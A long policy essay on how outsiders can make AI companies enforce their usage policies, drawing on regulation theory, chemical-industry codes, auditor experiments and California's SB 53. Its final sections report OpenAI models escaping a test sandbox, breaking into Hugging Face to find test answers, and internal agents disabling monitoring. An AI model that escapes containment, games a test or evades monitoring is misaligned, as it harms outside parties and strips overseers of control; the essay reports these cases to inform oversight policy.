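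*w* ≥ max{(*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*), (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*R* − *S*)} = 0.67

Scholz takes this result from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who showed that if neither kind of evasion beats complying, no other strategy does.

A typical industrial firm in Scholz's article has a discount factor of 0.8 a year, which is comfortably high enough for cooperation. But if the regulator needs two years to find out whether the firm complied, each round lasts two years and the discount factor per round, *w*, falls to 0.8² = 0.64. Complying is then worth 8.3, while evading every other round is worth 8.5, so the firm cheats. Slow detection can therefore undermine cooperation even if the penalties stay the same.

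Treating compliant firms harshly can also ruin cooperation. If closer supervision cut a compliant firm's reward from 3 to 2.5, the required discount factor would rise to 2.5 ÷ 2.5 = 1, and no firm values the future as much as the present. Similarly, an AI company that discloses how many violations it missed may get worse headlines than a rival that discloses nothing. Critics who want more disclosure should probably be gentler with the companies that provide it.

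### When the threat of exposure is enough

A simpler calculation leaves out the repeated game and asks if a single threat is large enough. A company that cares only about money will enforce a rule when:

probability of exposure × loss if exposed > cost of enforcing

If enforcing a rule costs a company $10 million and the chance of exposure for not enforcing it is 5%, enforcement saves money only if the loss from exposure would exceed $10 million ÷ 0.05 = $200 million. If the largest possible fine is $50 million, the other $150 million has to come from other losses, such as lawsuits and lost customers.

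More frequent exposure lowers the required loss. The required loss is $50 million if the chance of exposure is 20%, and $30 million if it is one in three, which Dyck and colleagues think is the most that ordinary scrutiny achieves for corporate fraud. A regulator that can't get larger fines from its legislature can often pay for more testing, which also raises the expected loss from a violation.

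Meta's decision about verifying advertisers failed the condition by a wide margin. Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads, while verification would have cost about $2 billion to introduce and up to 4.8% of revenue. Even if the fine had been certain, it wouldn't have justified the expense. Meta complied in Taiwan, where the fines would have exceeded its entire local profit.

Making a rule stricter can backfire for the same reason. Suppose the expected loss from breaking a rule is $10 million. A firm will comply if the rule costs $8 million to follow, but not if a stricter version costs $12 million, so the stricter version protects nobody. Ayres and Braithwaite take this argument from the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser and use it to defend different standards for firms with different costs.

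In some models, raising penalties also has diminishing returns. Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, studies a large population in which some players use tit-for-tat and others always defect. Cooperation spreads once the share of cooperators passes a tipping point, and the benefit of punishing defectors more severely falls off sharply. The players in this model are equals, not a regulator and a firm, so the result is only a hint that the first credible fine may do more than later increases.

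The calculation leaves out how much managers care about reputation. Executives whose companies had been through public scandals told Braithwaite and a colleague, Brent Fisse, that they cared deeply about their reputations, even though the scandals rarely did serious financial damage. Exposure may therefore deter some companies more than the expected financial loss alone would.

### Capture

Scholz's game requires a regulator that wants compliance, but a captured regulator serves the firms it is supposed to police. In his pollution example, strict enforcement removes an extra 25 tons of pollution whatever the firm does. If the regulator values the industry's political support for flexibility more than removing those 25 tons, it will always be flexible and the firm will always evade.

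The conditions that help regulators and firms cooperate also help regulatory capture. The Australian agencies that prosecuted least tended to oversee a few firms in one industry and to send the same inspectors back repeatedly. Those inspectors may have built trust or become too friendly with the firms, and the data fit both explanations. Rotating inspectors reduces the risk of corruption but destroys the relationships that make cooperation work.

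Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is tripartism, which adds a public-interest group alongside the regulator and the firm. The group sees everything the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations, and can sue or prosecute the firm if the regulator won't. In a factory, the group could be a trade union whose safety representative accompanies the inspector. Firms can capture these groups too, so other groups must be able to compete for the role. This competition would matter in AI, where Common Sense Media, for example, takes money from OpenAI while testing its products.

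*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) summarises critics' worries that under tripartism, outside groups would become shadow regulators, people would dispute whom those groups represent, and negotiations would stall. An AI company would also object to showing an outside group its users' chats or its methods for catching criminals. A narrower version might give the group case summaries with names removed and a right to appeal when the regulator closes a case. The group would lose some of its power, but this would avoid most of the privacy problem.

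### Too many firms and too little information

Tit-for-tat requires the regulator to know what the firm did in the last round, because it can't escalate against a firm it never catches. Baldwin and Black describe how badly detection can fail in English sea fishing. Boats move around, land their catch at many sites and meet few inspectors. Regulators rely on crews to report their own catches, but many under-report, and nobody can tell how many violations go undetected.

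One common remedy is risk-based regulation, in which inspectors concentrate on the firms most likely to cause serious harm. Baldwin and Black warn that this can leave many small offenders alone and miss new kinds of risk. Random inspections help with both problems, because every firm then faces some chance of a visit.

Tit-for-tat depends on a clear signal, and a firm that answers to several regulators may not know whose signal to follow. X, for example, has had to answer Ofcom, the ICO and the European Commission about Grok, under different laws and on different timetables. A company in that position can satisfy the most urgent regulator and neglect the others. The regulators could reduce the confusion by agreeing on who leads and what the company must fix first.

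Baldwin and Black also question whether persuasion should always come first. If a mistake could be catastrophic, the regulator may need to begin near the top of the enforcement pyramid. This seems clearly right. If a model is helping people make biological weapons, a regulator shouldn't send a friendly letter and wait a month. In Braithwaite's later work, regulators also treat firms differently. They still begin by negotiating, but then deter firms that calculate whether compliance is in their interest and shut down those that are incompetent or irrational.

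Another complaint is that responsive regulation is unfair, because it bases the penalty on how well a firm cooperates rather than on how much harm it did. A company that let thousands of abusive images through and apologised could get a warning, while a small business that argued about a missing privacy notice could get a fine. A minimum penalty for serious harm would fix the worst cases, and the regulator could still use cooperation to decide how far above the minimum to go.

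### Does responsive regulation work in practice?

The theory drew on a lot of fieldwork, but by 2009 few researchers had tested it as a whole. For *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked businesses how an enforcement agency had reacted to them during investigations. They found little tit-for-tat. Where it occurred, they found a little evidence that it changed firms' behaviour and none that it changed their attitudes. A more conciliatory approach, based on restorative justice, was associated with better attitudes but not better behaviour.

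One reply is that a strategy can't show much effect if regulators rarely use it. But rare use also counts against the theory, because advice that regulators find too hard to follow isn't very useful.

A later article, *The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011), is more encouraging. It draws on answers from 999 large Australian businesses about the country's competition and consumer regulator. The regulator's former chairman, Allan Fels, had publicised its cases aggressively, and businesses complained of trial by media. Businesses that saw the regulator as both strong and fair had better attitudes to compliance and managed it better. Fear alone had some influence on how businesses managed compliance. However, only a minority saw the regulator as both strong and fair, and firms' own resources and management styles probably mattered more. Compliance could also have affected firms' views of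 the regulator, since a firm that already complies has less reason to think the regulator unfair.

The *Responsive regulation* page on John Braithwaite's website lists later research as evidence that the theory works, including a 2016 systematic review of ways to deter corporate crime. Overall, there is decent evidence for combining toughness with fairness but little for strict tit-for-tat.

### How well AI companies fit the theory

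Of the conditions for responsive regulation, AI companies best meet the one that requires repeated dealings with the regulator. A handful of companies run the most widely used chatbots, and Ofcom or the European Commission can expect to deal with each of them for years. The thousands of businesses that build on their models don't meet this condition, and neither does anyone who downloads a model's weights and disappears. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion won't work on a profit-seeking firm that the regulator will never deal with again.

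Even a large AI company may not care enough about later rounds. If its managers believe that the next two years will decide who wins the market, their discount factor could be well below 0.67, however long the company survives. A start-up about to run out of money could also have a discount factor that low.

A bigger problem is that outsiders can't see most violations. They also respond slowly, as Ofcom's undecided case against X shows. X quickly fixed its age checks, which suggests that fast, specific complaints work better than broad investigations.

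The theory also assumes that the authorities reward a company for following good rules. When Anthropic kept its two restrictions, it got the game's sucker's payoff from the Department of War.

Several rungs of the pyramid exist for companies that break the law. Far fewer exist for a company that breaks only its own usage policy:

| Rung | The company broke a law | The company only failed to enforce its usage policy |
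|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A regulator's letter, such as Ofcom's to X | A private report from researchers |
| Warning | A formal investigation | Public criticism |
| Fine | Up to 10% of revenue under Britain's Online Safety Act | Usually none |
| Suspension | A court order blocking the site in Britain | A partner, such as an app store, cuts the company off |
| Loss of licence | In most countries there is no licence to lose, though export controls can keep a model off the market | None |

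The most serious gap is the lack of a fine. Under usage policies, the company "may" suspend violators, so a company that suspends nobody hasn't clearly broken a promise. After bad publicity, the next penalty is often that a business partner cuts the company off. That is too severe for a moderate failure, so partners will rarely do it, just as a broadcasting regulator won't take a station off the air over a minor breach.

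Baldwin and Black discuss a three-sided version of the pyramid, in which trade associations and companies can act when the state lacks a suitable sanction. For instance, a cloud provider that sells an AI model could require an outside audit after a serious failure and suspend sales only if the developer refused. The audit would provide an intermediate step without a new law. But the provider also earns money from the model, so it may not want an audit to uncover problems.

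Researchers and journalists can play a form of tit-for-tat without legal powers by reporting violations privately with a deadline, checking again, and publishing if the company has done nothing. Shen and colleagues' private report to OpenAI was enough to clear most of the misused GPTs on their list, but their second search found more. If a company expects researchers to check again, it has a reason to keep looking for violations after it has dealt with the ones they reported.

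## What other industries show about self-regulation

AI companies have been policing their users for only a few years, but researchers have decades of records on chemical plants, factories and building sites. Much of their work concerns decoupling, a gap between the rules an organisation publishes and what it does. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their rules because outsiders expect to see them, and then keep everyday work separate from those rules. This can happen without bad faith, as when a company publishes a rule it intends to enforce but never hires the people to do so. Grok's safety team of two or three may be an example.

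An industry-wide code of conduct can make decoupling harder to spot. When companies answer criticism separately, the differences in their responses help outsiders guess which ones are serious. Once they all sign the same code, they look alike. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, call this a "smoke screen". Companies with poor records may join to hide among better ones, and members may stop trying because membership already protects them.

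Other scholars think a code can work without penalties, because executives are embarrassed to lag behind their peers, new norms take hold inside companies, and members teach each other what works.

### A code without penalties

The American chemical industry has tried regulating itself. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's trade association set up Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt. The code contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Members set their own targets and graded their own progress in a yearly report signed by the chief executive. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King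 and Lenox wrote, and a member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. American factories must report their toxic chemical releases to the government every year, whether or not they belong to a trade association. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below the level they predicted from its size and line of business.

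The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than predicted. After joining, they improved slightly more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where one point is roughly a standard deviation among similar facilities. The difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, but that test is weak because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

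From 1990, when the code began, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, by about 11 percentage points a year, while members sped up by only about two. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have influenced non-members more than members, perhaps because campaigners turned their attention to companies that hadn't signed.

Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that these methods miss. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using reasons for joining that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, if Dow joined because local officials were pressing it about a plant in New Jersey, that pressure wouldn't directly change what its plant in Louisiana emitted. They estimate from data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 that membership raised a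 plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the code. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year, so joining cancelled out about four years of that decline.

It's unwise to rely on the size of the published estimate, a 15.1% rise in pollution per employee, because it changed so much between drafts. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used 2,735 plants and found no significant average effect on the same measure. Its 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% fall to a 12% rise, which excludes the published figure. But neither version found evidence that the code reduced pollution, and the draft's interval allows for only a trivial reduction.

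The draft also shows how easily a code can look successful. During the 1990s, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.6% for non-members. The trade association could have quoted those figures truthfully, but members started out dirtier, and dirty plants have more cheap ways to improve. Similarly, an AI company that reports a steep fall in violations may have started with an unusually large number of them.

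### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the code, the estimated fall was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% if the starting rate was about the same. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

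The most likely reason for the difference is that accidents harm the company itself. An explosion destroys its equipment, injures its workers and attracts publicity. Legal emissions mostly harm the neighbours, and few people notice them. A code that spreads good safety practice helps companies do what they already had reason to do, but it can't make them spend money for other people's benefit.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up to inspect its own plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies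 and less competition than the chemical industry, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain the reduced risk.

Trade associations can seldom make such threats themselves, partly because competition law restricts how far rivals may punish one another. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that effective programmes face pressure from government or campaign groups and have impartial checks on compliance. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Responsible Care made independent certification mandatory for all participants in 2005, more than 15 years after the programme began.

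### When inspectors are nearby

Some companies keep their promises to police themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined what distinguishes them, using a sample of American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

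The finding about competitors makes sense, because a company that expects its rivals to get away with cheating loses money by behaving well. The finding about threats has at least two explanations. Threats may make managers resentful, so that they do the minimum, or regulators may tend to threaten companies that never meant to change. The study can't fully separate these explanations because regulators didn't threaten facilities at random. Either way, a promise made under threat is a poor predictor of what a company will do, and X made many of its January 2026 promises about Grok under threat.

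These results fit Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of a regulator that keeps its biggest sanctions in reserve. They give less support to the idea that self-regulation can reform a bad company. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary deterrence.

In 2016 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the 8 million workplaces that had to follow its rules. Publicity can help each inspection influence more workplaces. In 2009 OSHA adopted a standard policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade magazines whenever an inspection led to a fine above $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the rest.

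The cutoff made it possible to measure the effect of publicity. A workplace with a $41,000 fine had probably behaved about as badly as one with a $39,000 fine, but only the larger fine triggered a press release. If nearby firms improved more after fines just above the cutoff than after fines just below it, publicity was the likely cause. OSHA hadn't announced the cutoff, so firms couldn't plan around it.

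Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used this method and found that a press release led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. In Johnson's 2017 draft, workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of the publicized one had 1.7 fewer violations, a fall of 73%. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace itself by 28% to 48%.

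The draft put the equivalent number of inspections at 40 or more and called that estimate conservative. The gap between 40 and 210 shows that the conversion depends heavily on assumptions, though even 40 inspections would be a remarkable effect for a page of text.

In the draft, bad press about a neighbour led workplaces to improve only in areas where trade unions were strong, whether or not their own workers belonged to one. Johnson's explanation is that publicity works through people with the bargaining power to demand changes from the employer, such as safer conditions or higher wages. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, the decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the policy.

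Publicity may also need a penalty to change behavior. Johnson cites research on the Environmental Protection Agency by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, who found that inspections ending in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect on other plants.

### Auditors who work for the firms they check

Much of what outsiders know about a company comes from auditors whom the company hires. The Indian state of Gujarat used this arrangement to monitor pollution. Industrial plants chose and paid private auditors, who measured emissions and reported them to the state regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

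In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in a two-year field experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

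Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

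The researchers chose at random which plants got the new rules, so this experiment is much stronger evidence than anything on Responsible Care. Its main weakness is that they changed several things at once. Assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally, repeating their measurements and offering bonuses may each have helped, or one of these changes may have produced nearly all of the effect. A company that adopts only the cheapest part, such as choosing its auditor from an approved list, can't cite the experiment as evidence for its approach.

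The honest reports also went to Gujarat's regulator, which could close a plant, so managers had reason to fear a bad result. If the regulator had ignored the reports, auditors might still have become more truthful, but the plants probably wouldn't have become cleaner.

### A voluntary code that outsiders monitored

All of this evidence concerns physical hazards. The closest parallel to a usage policy is a code on online speech. On 31 May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed on a code of conduct on illegal hate speech with the European Commission, promising to review most reports within 24 hours and remove illegal posts. Later signatories included Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and LinkedIn (Pingen, 2021). The code had no fines. Instead, every year or so, organisations across the EU reported posts they considered illegal, recorded what the platforms did and sent the results to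 the Commission, which published them.

| Results published | Share of reported content removed |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28% |
| June 2017 | 59% |
| January 2018 | 70% |
| February 2019 | 72% |
| June 2020 | 71% |
| October 2021 | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 63.6% |
| April 2026 (for 2025) | 60.6% |

The removal rate more than doubled within 14 months. Regular public measurement probably helped, since executives don't want their company to rank last in the Commission's press release. But Germany passed a law in 2017 that threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to deal with illegal posts. Several signatories had to hire reviewers for Germany anyway, and there is no group of similar platforms outside the code to compare them with. So the early rise doesn't show that a voluntary code can work without legal pressure.

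The later decline happened while the monitoring continued, so being measured every year was evidently not enough to keep performance up. The European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) reports that platforms reviewed 90.4% of notices within a day in 2020, 81% in 2021 and 64.4% in 2022. TikTok was the only company that got faster.

Removal rates varied widely between companies. In 2022 YouTube removed 90.4% of the posts reported to it and Twitter removed 45.4%, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). Twitter's rate had been 49.8% the year before. The monitors did their work in the spring, before Elon Musk bought the company in October, so he can't have caused the fall.

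The code became part of the framework of the Digital Services Act in 2025. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) combine independent monitoring with the companies' own data. *Online Hate Moderation* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports a removal rate of 60.6% for 2025 and fewer swift removals than before. The three-point drop from 2022 could easily come from a different mix of posts or platforms, but the rate didn't recover after the code gained legal backing.

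Platforms removed 60.6% of the posts that monitors reported, but they weren't necessarily wrong to leave up the other 39.4%. The monitors decided which posts to report, and some of those posts may have been legal. A platform could also score 100% by deleting every post anyone complained about. The Commission warns in its factsheet that the figures do not reflect how common illegal hate speech is. More importantly, the table doesn't measure unprompted enforcement. Every removal in it followed an outsider's report, so a platform that never looked for hate speech itself could rank first.

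### Why firms comply when penalties are small

The evidence so far suggests that firms need a credible penalty, but a well-known puzzle in environmental economics points the other way. In *Regulatory dealing*, Heyes and Rickman (1999) note that the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it sees and that the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms still comply a good deal of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who offered an explanation in 1988.

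A firm may comply even when the expected fine is less than the cost of complying, because enforcement can depend on its past record. This is Harrington's explanation, as Coria and Zhang summarise it in *The Harrington Paradox Squared*. The regulator watches one group of firms closely and mostly leaves the others alone. Suppose complying costs a closely watched firm $10 million a year, and breaking the rule carries a 40% chance of an inspection and a $20 million fine if the firm is caught. The expected fine is $8 million, so breaking the rule looks cheaper. But if the regulator also moves firms that pass an inspection into the group it mostly leaves alone, complying brings a 40% chance of that move. If the move is worth more than $5 million to the firm, that chance is worth more than the $2 million difference, so the firm complies.

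In Harrington's model, some firms comply only while the regulator is watching them closely. They do so to move to a group that is inspected less, where they can break the rule more safely. In a laboratory experiment, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had participants move between two inspection groups and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts.

Heyes and Rickman propose a different explanation, called regulatory dealing. A regulator that looks weak may be tolerating a firm's violations in one place in return for better compliance in another. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note in a study of paper mills that researchers outside economics emphasise social norms and company culture. Braithwaite's nursing home managers, who said they made expensive changes because it was the law, would be an example.

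The paradox may also be smaller than it seems. In *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, Nyborg and Telle (2006) studied enforcement in Norway and at first found the usual pattern of less than one inspection a year, few fines and few serious violations. But most of the paradox disappeared when they separated minor violations from serious ones. Minor violations were common and the authorities were lax about them, while serious violations were rare and the authorities credibly threatened to punish them harshly. In an earlier version, *A dissolving paradox*, they argue that the paradox is "not well documented" in other countries either, but accept that their own result may hold only for Norway.

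AI companies' enforcement would be worth separating in the same way. Almost no law punishes a company for neglecting its usage policy, yet Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months. Banning spammers can save a company money, so the bans would be a Harrington paradox only if many of them fell on profitable customers whose conduct was legal.

### What carries over to AI companies

King and Lenox could do their study because the government made every large chemical plant report the same chemicals in the same units. They warn that in many industries an investigation like theirs "would be almost impossible", and AI is currently one of those industries. No authority collects comparable counts of usage policy violations from all AI companies, and a violation is harder to define than a pound of a chemical. The sizes of the effects found in other industries, such as 15.9% more pollution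 or 69.3% fewer accidents, therefore can't be used to estimate effects in AI.

King and Lenox mention that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program may have seemed dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately. This problem is greater for AI companies because they decide how hard to look for violations, as Amazon's scan of its training data showed.

Some of the reasons behind these findings apply to AI even without comparable emissions data. One is that a code has more effect when following it also benefits the company. AI companies have strong reasons to stop people from stealing their models or running up unpaid computing bills, and a shared code could help them do so, much as Responsible Care seems to have helped chemical companies reduce accidents. They have far less reason to stop a customer who pays well and harms strangers. Meta's scam advertisements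 closely resemble the chemical industry's pollution in this respect, because both mostly harm people outside the company.

The worst AI companies may not be the most eager to sign codes. Heavier polluters were more likely to join the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, but the first companies to sign the White House commitments scored higher than those that signed two months later. The White House approached particular companies, whereas chemical companies joined a trade association that offered other benefits. In both cases, signing was poor evidence of what a company would do.

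The Gujarat result should carry over best, because an auditor who depends on a client for work has the same conflict of interest whether they measure smoke or review chats. Repeating the measurements would be harder, however. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney, but two people who read the same chat may disagree about whether it broke a rule. Shen and colleagues' two reviewers disagreed about 14% of the GPTs they read. A back-check on an AI auditor would have to allow for about that much honest disagreement before treating a difference as a sign of cheating.

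Publicity should work on AI companies to some extent, since skilled employees are hard to replace and can quit or protest, as Microsoft's did. But OSHA's press releases reached small employers who may never have thought about an inspection, whereas OpenAI and Google already expect journalists to write about their failures, so one more story probably changes their behaviour much less. The effect may be larger on the thousands of businesses that build products on their models. When OpenAI suspended FoloToy, every other maker of talking toys had a reason to check what its product would say to a child.

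Short and Toffel's findings and Harrington's depend most on routine inspections. A regulator can't reward a good record by inspecting less if it never inspects, and no agency regularly checks how AI companies enforce their usage policies, though GAO tested four chatbots once. App stores and other business partners come closest to doing routine inspections because they can review a product at any time, which may be why Google's rule had such a lasting effect on Gettr and Truth Social.

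Outsiders could test AI companies with the method behind the EU code, which needs neither emissions data nor inspectors with legal powers. Every year, they would report violations to several companies in the same way and at the same time, then publish the removal rates. This would work for GPTs in OpenAI's store and pictures that Grok posts on X, which anyone can see, but not for private chats, where only the user and the company know there is anything to report.

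## Choosing an outside mechanism for AI companies

Publishing removal rates can embarrass a company, but it can't give outsiders access to the company's records or force it to change a product. Other mechanisms can do one or both, but they differ in what they can detect, what they can impose, how fast they work and how easily a company can evade them. Outsiders used most of them against AI companies in 2026, so their weaknesses are now easier to see.

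### California's law on safety frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, lets the state punish a company for breaking its own safety framework. Large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

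SB 53 barely covers usage policies. It requires a company that releases a covered model to publish any general restrictions on the model's use, but not to enforce them. If OpenAI let a paying customer use ChatGPT to commit fraud for a year, it probably wouldn't be violating this law.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis of the bill. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that saved $10 million by skipping a promised safeguard would still gain after being fined, unless the state counted at least ten violations. The fine therefore matters less than the public finding that the company broke its promise, which customers and other plaintiffs could use against it.

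The state learns of violations mainly from published documents and from employees. A company may not punish employees who work on critical safety risks for telling the Attorney General about a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it may not use contracts to prevent them from doing so. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. These protections are strong, but the employee still has to choose to report. Enforced self-regulation, as Ayres and Braithwaite describe it, would make some of these reports compulsory.

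A company can evade the law most easily by changing its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, and nobody in government has to approve either. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic meets its legal duties through its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the state probably had no grounds to act when Anthropic weakened the promise to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

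The computing threshold leaves another gap. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this count includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts. So the law's main duties may not apply to many of the models that people use every day. Legislators expected the definition to become outdated and told California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes by 1 January 2027.

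### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

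OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI argued that the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk comes with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy, although the company has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relies on proxy tests.

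OpenAI published this interpretation on the day it needed it, though its staff may have meant it all along. The company could have amended the framework first. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover breaking the framework, so the case depends on what the framework required. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a similar rule here would give companies a reason to write clearly.

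The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Ten months later, no finding or penalty appears to have become public. Outsiders can't tell whether the state accepted OpenAI's reading, is still working on the case or never opened one. The Midas Project can't sue because only the Attorney General can. Even a short public letter accepting OpenAI's reading would have helped every developer understand what such wording commits it to.

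### The Hugging Face attack and the duty to report

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a July 2026 test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, they were looking for the answers to the test.

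Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Everything OpenAI did about the attack was therefore prompted from outside.

KQED reports that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth, which KQED leaves out, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. No one has to be injured, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

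Whether the attack fell under the fourth kind is arguable, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, which isn't quite the same as eliciting deception of OpenAI. A later disclosure may fit better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says that in October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. But the company is the first to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, and the state can't correct that judgement if it never learns of it.

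A simpler rule would require companies to report every time a model escapes a test environment, whether or not anyone was hurt. Officials would have to sort through many reports of trivial escapes, but they would at least learn how often escapes happen. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that have disclosed any, and outsiders can't tell whether the other developers' models are better contained or their escapes have gone undisclosed.

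### New York and the European Union

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that New York was still considering its own bill when SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet seen how New York will enforce it. A federal law could override both states' laws.

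The EU has much stronger powers on paper. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

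The EU also covers more models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add models trained with less computing to the list. The Commission can therefore probably regulate some of the Claude models that fall outside SB 53.

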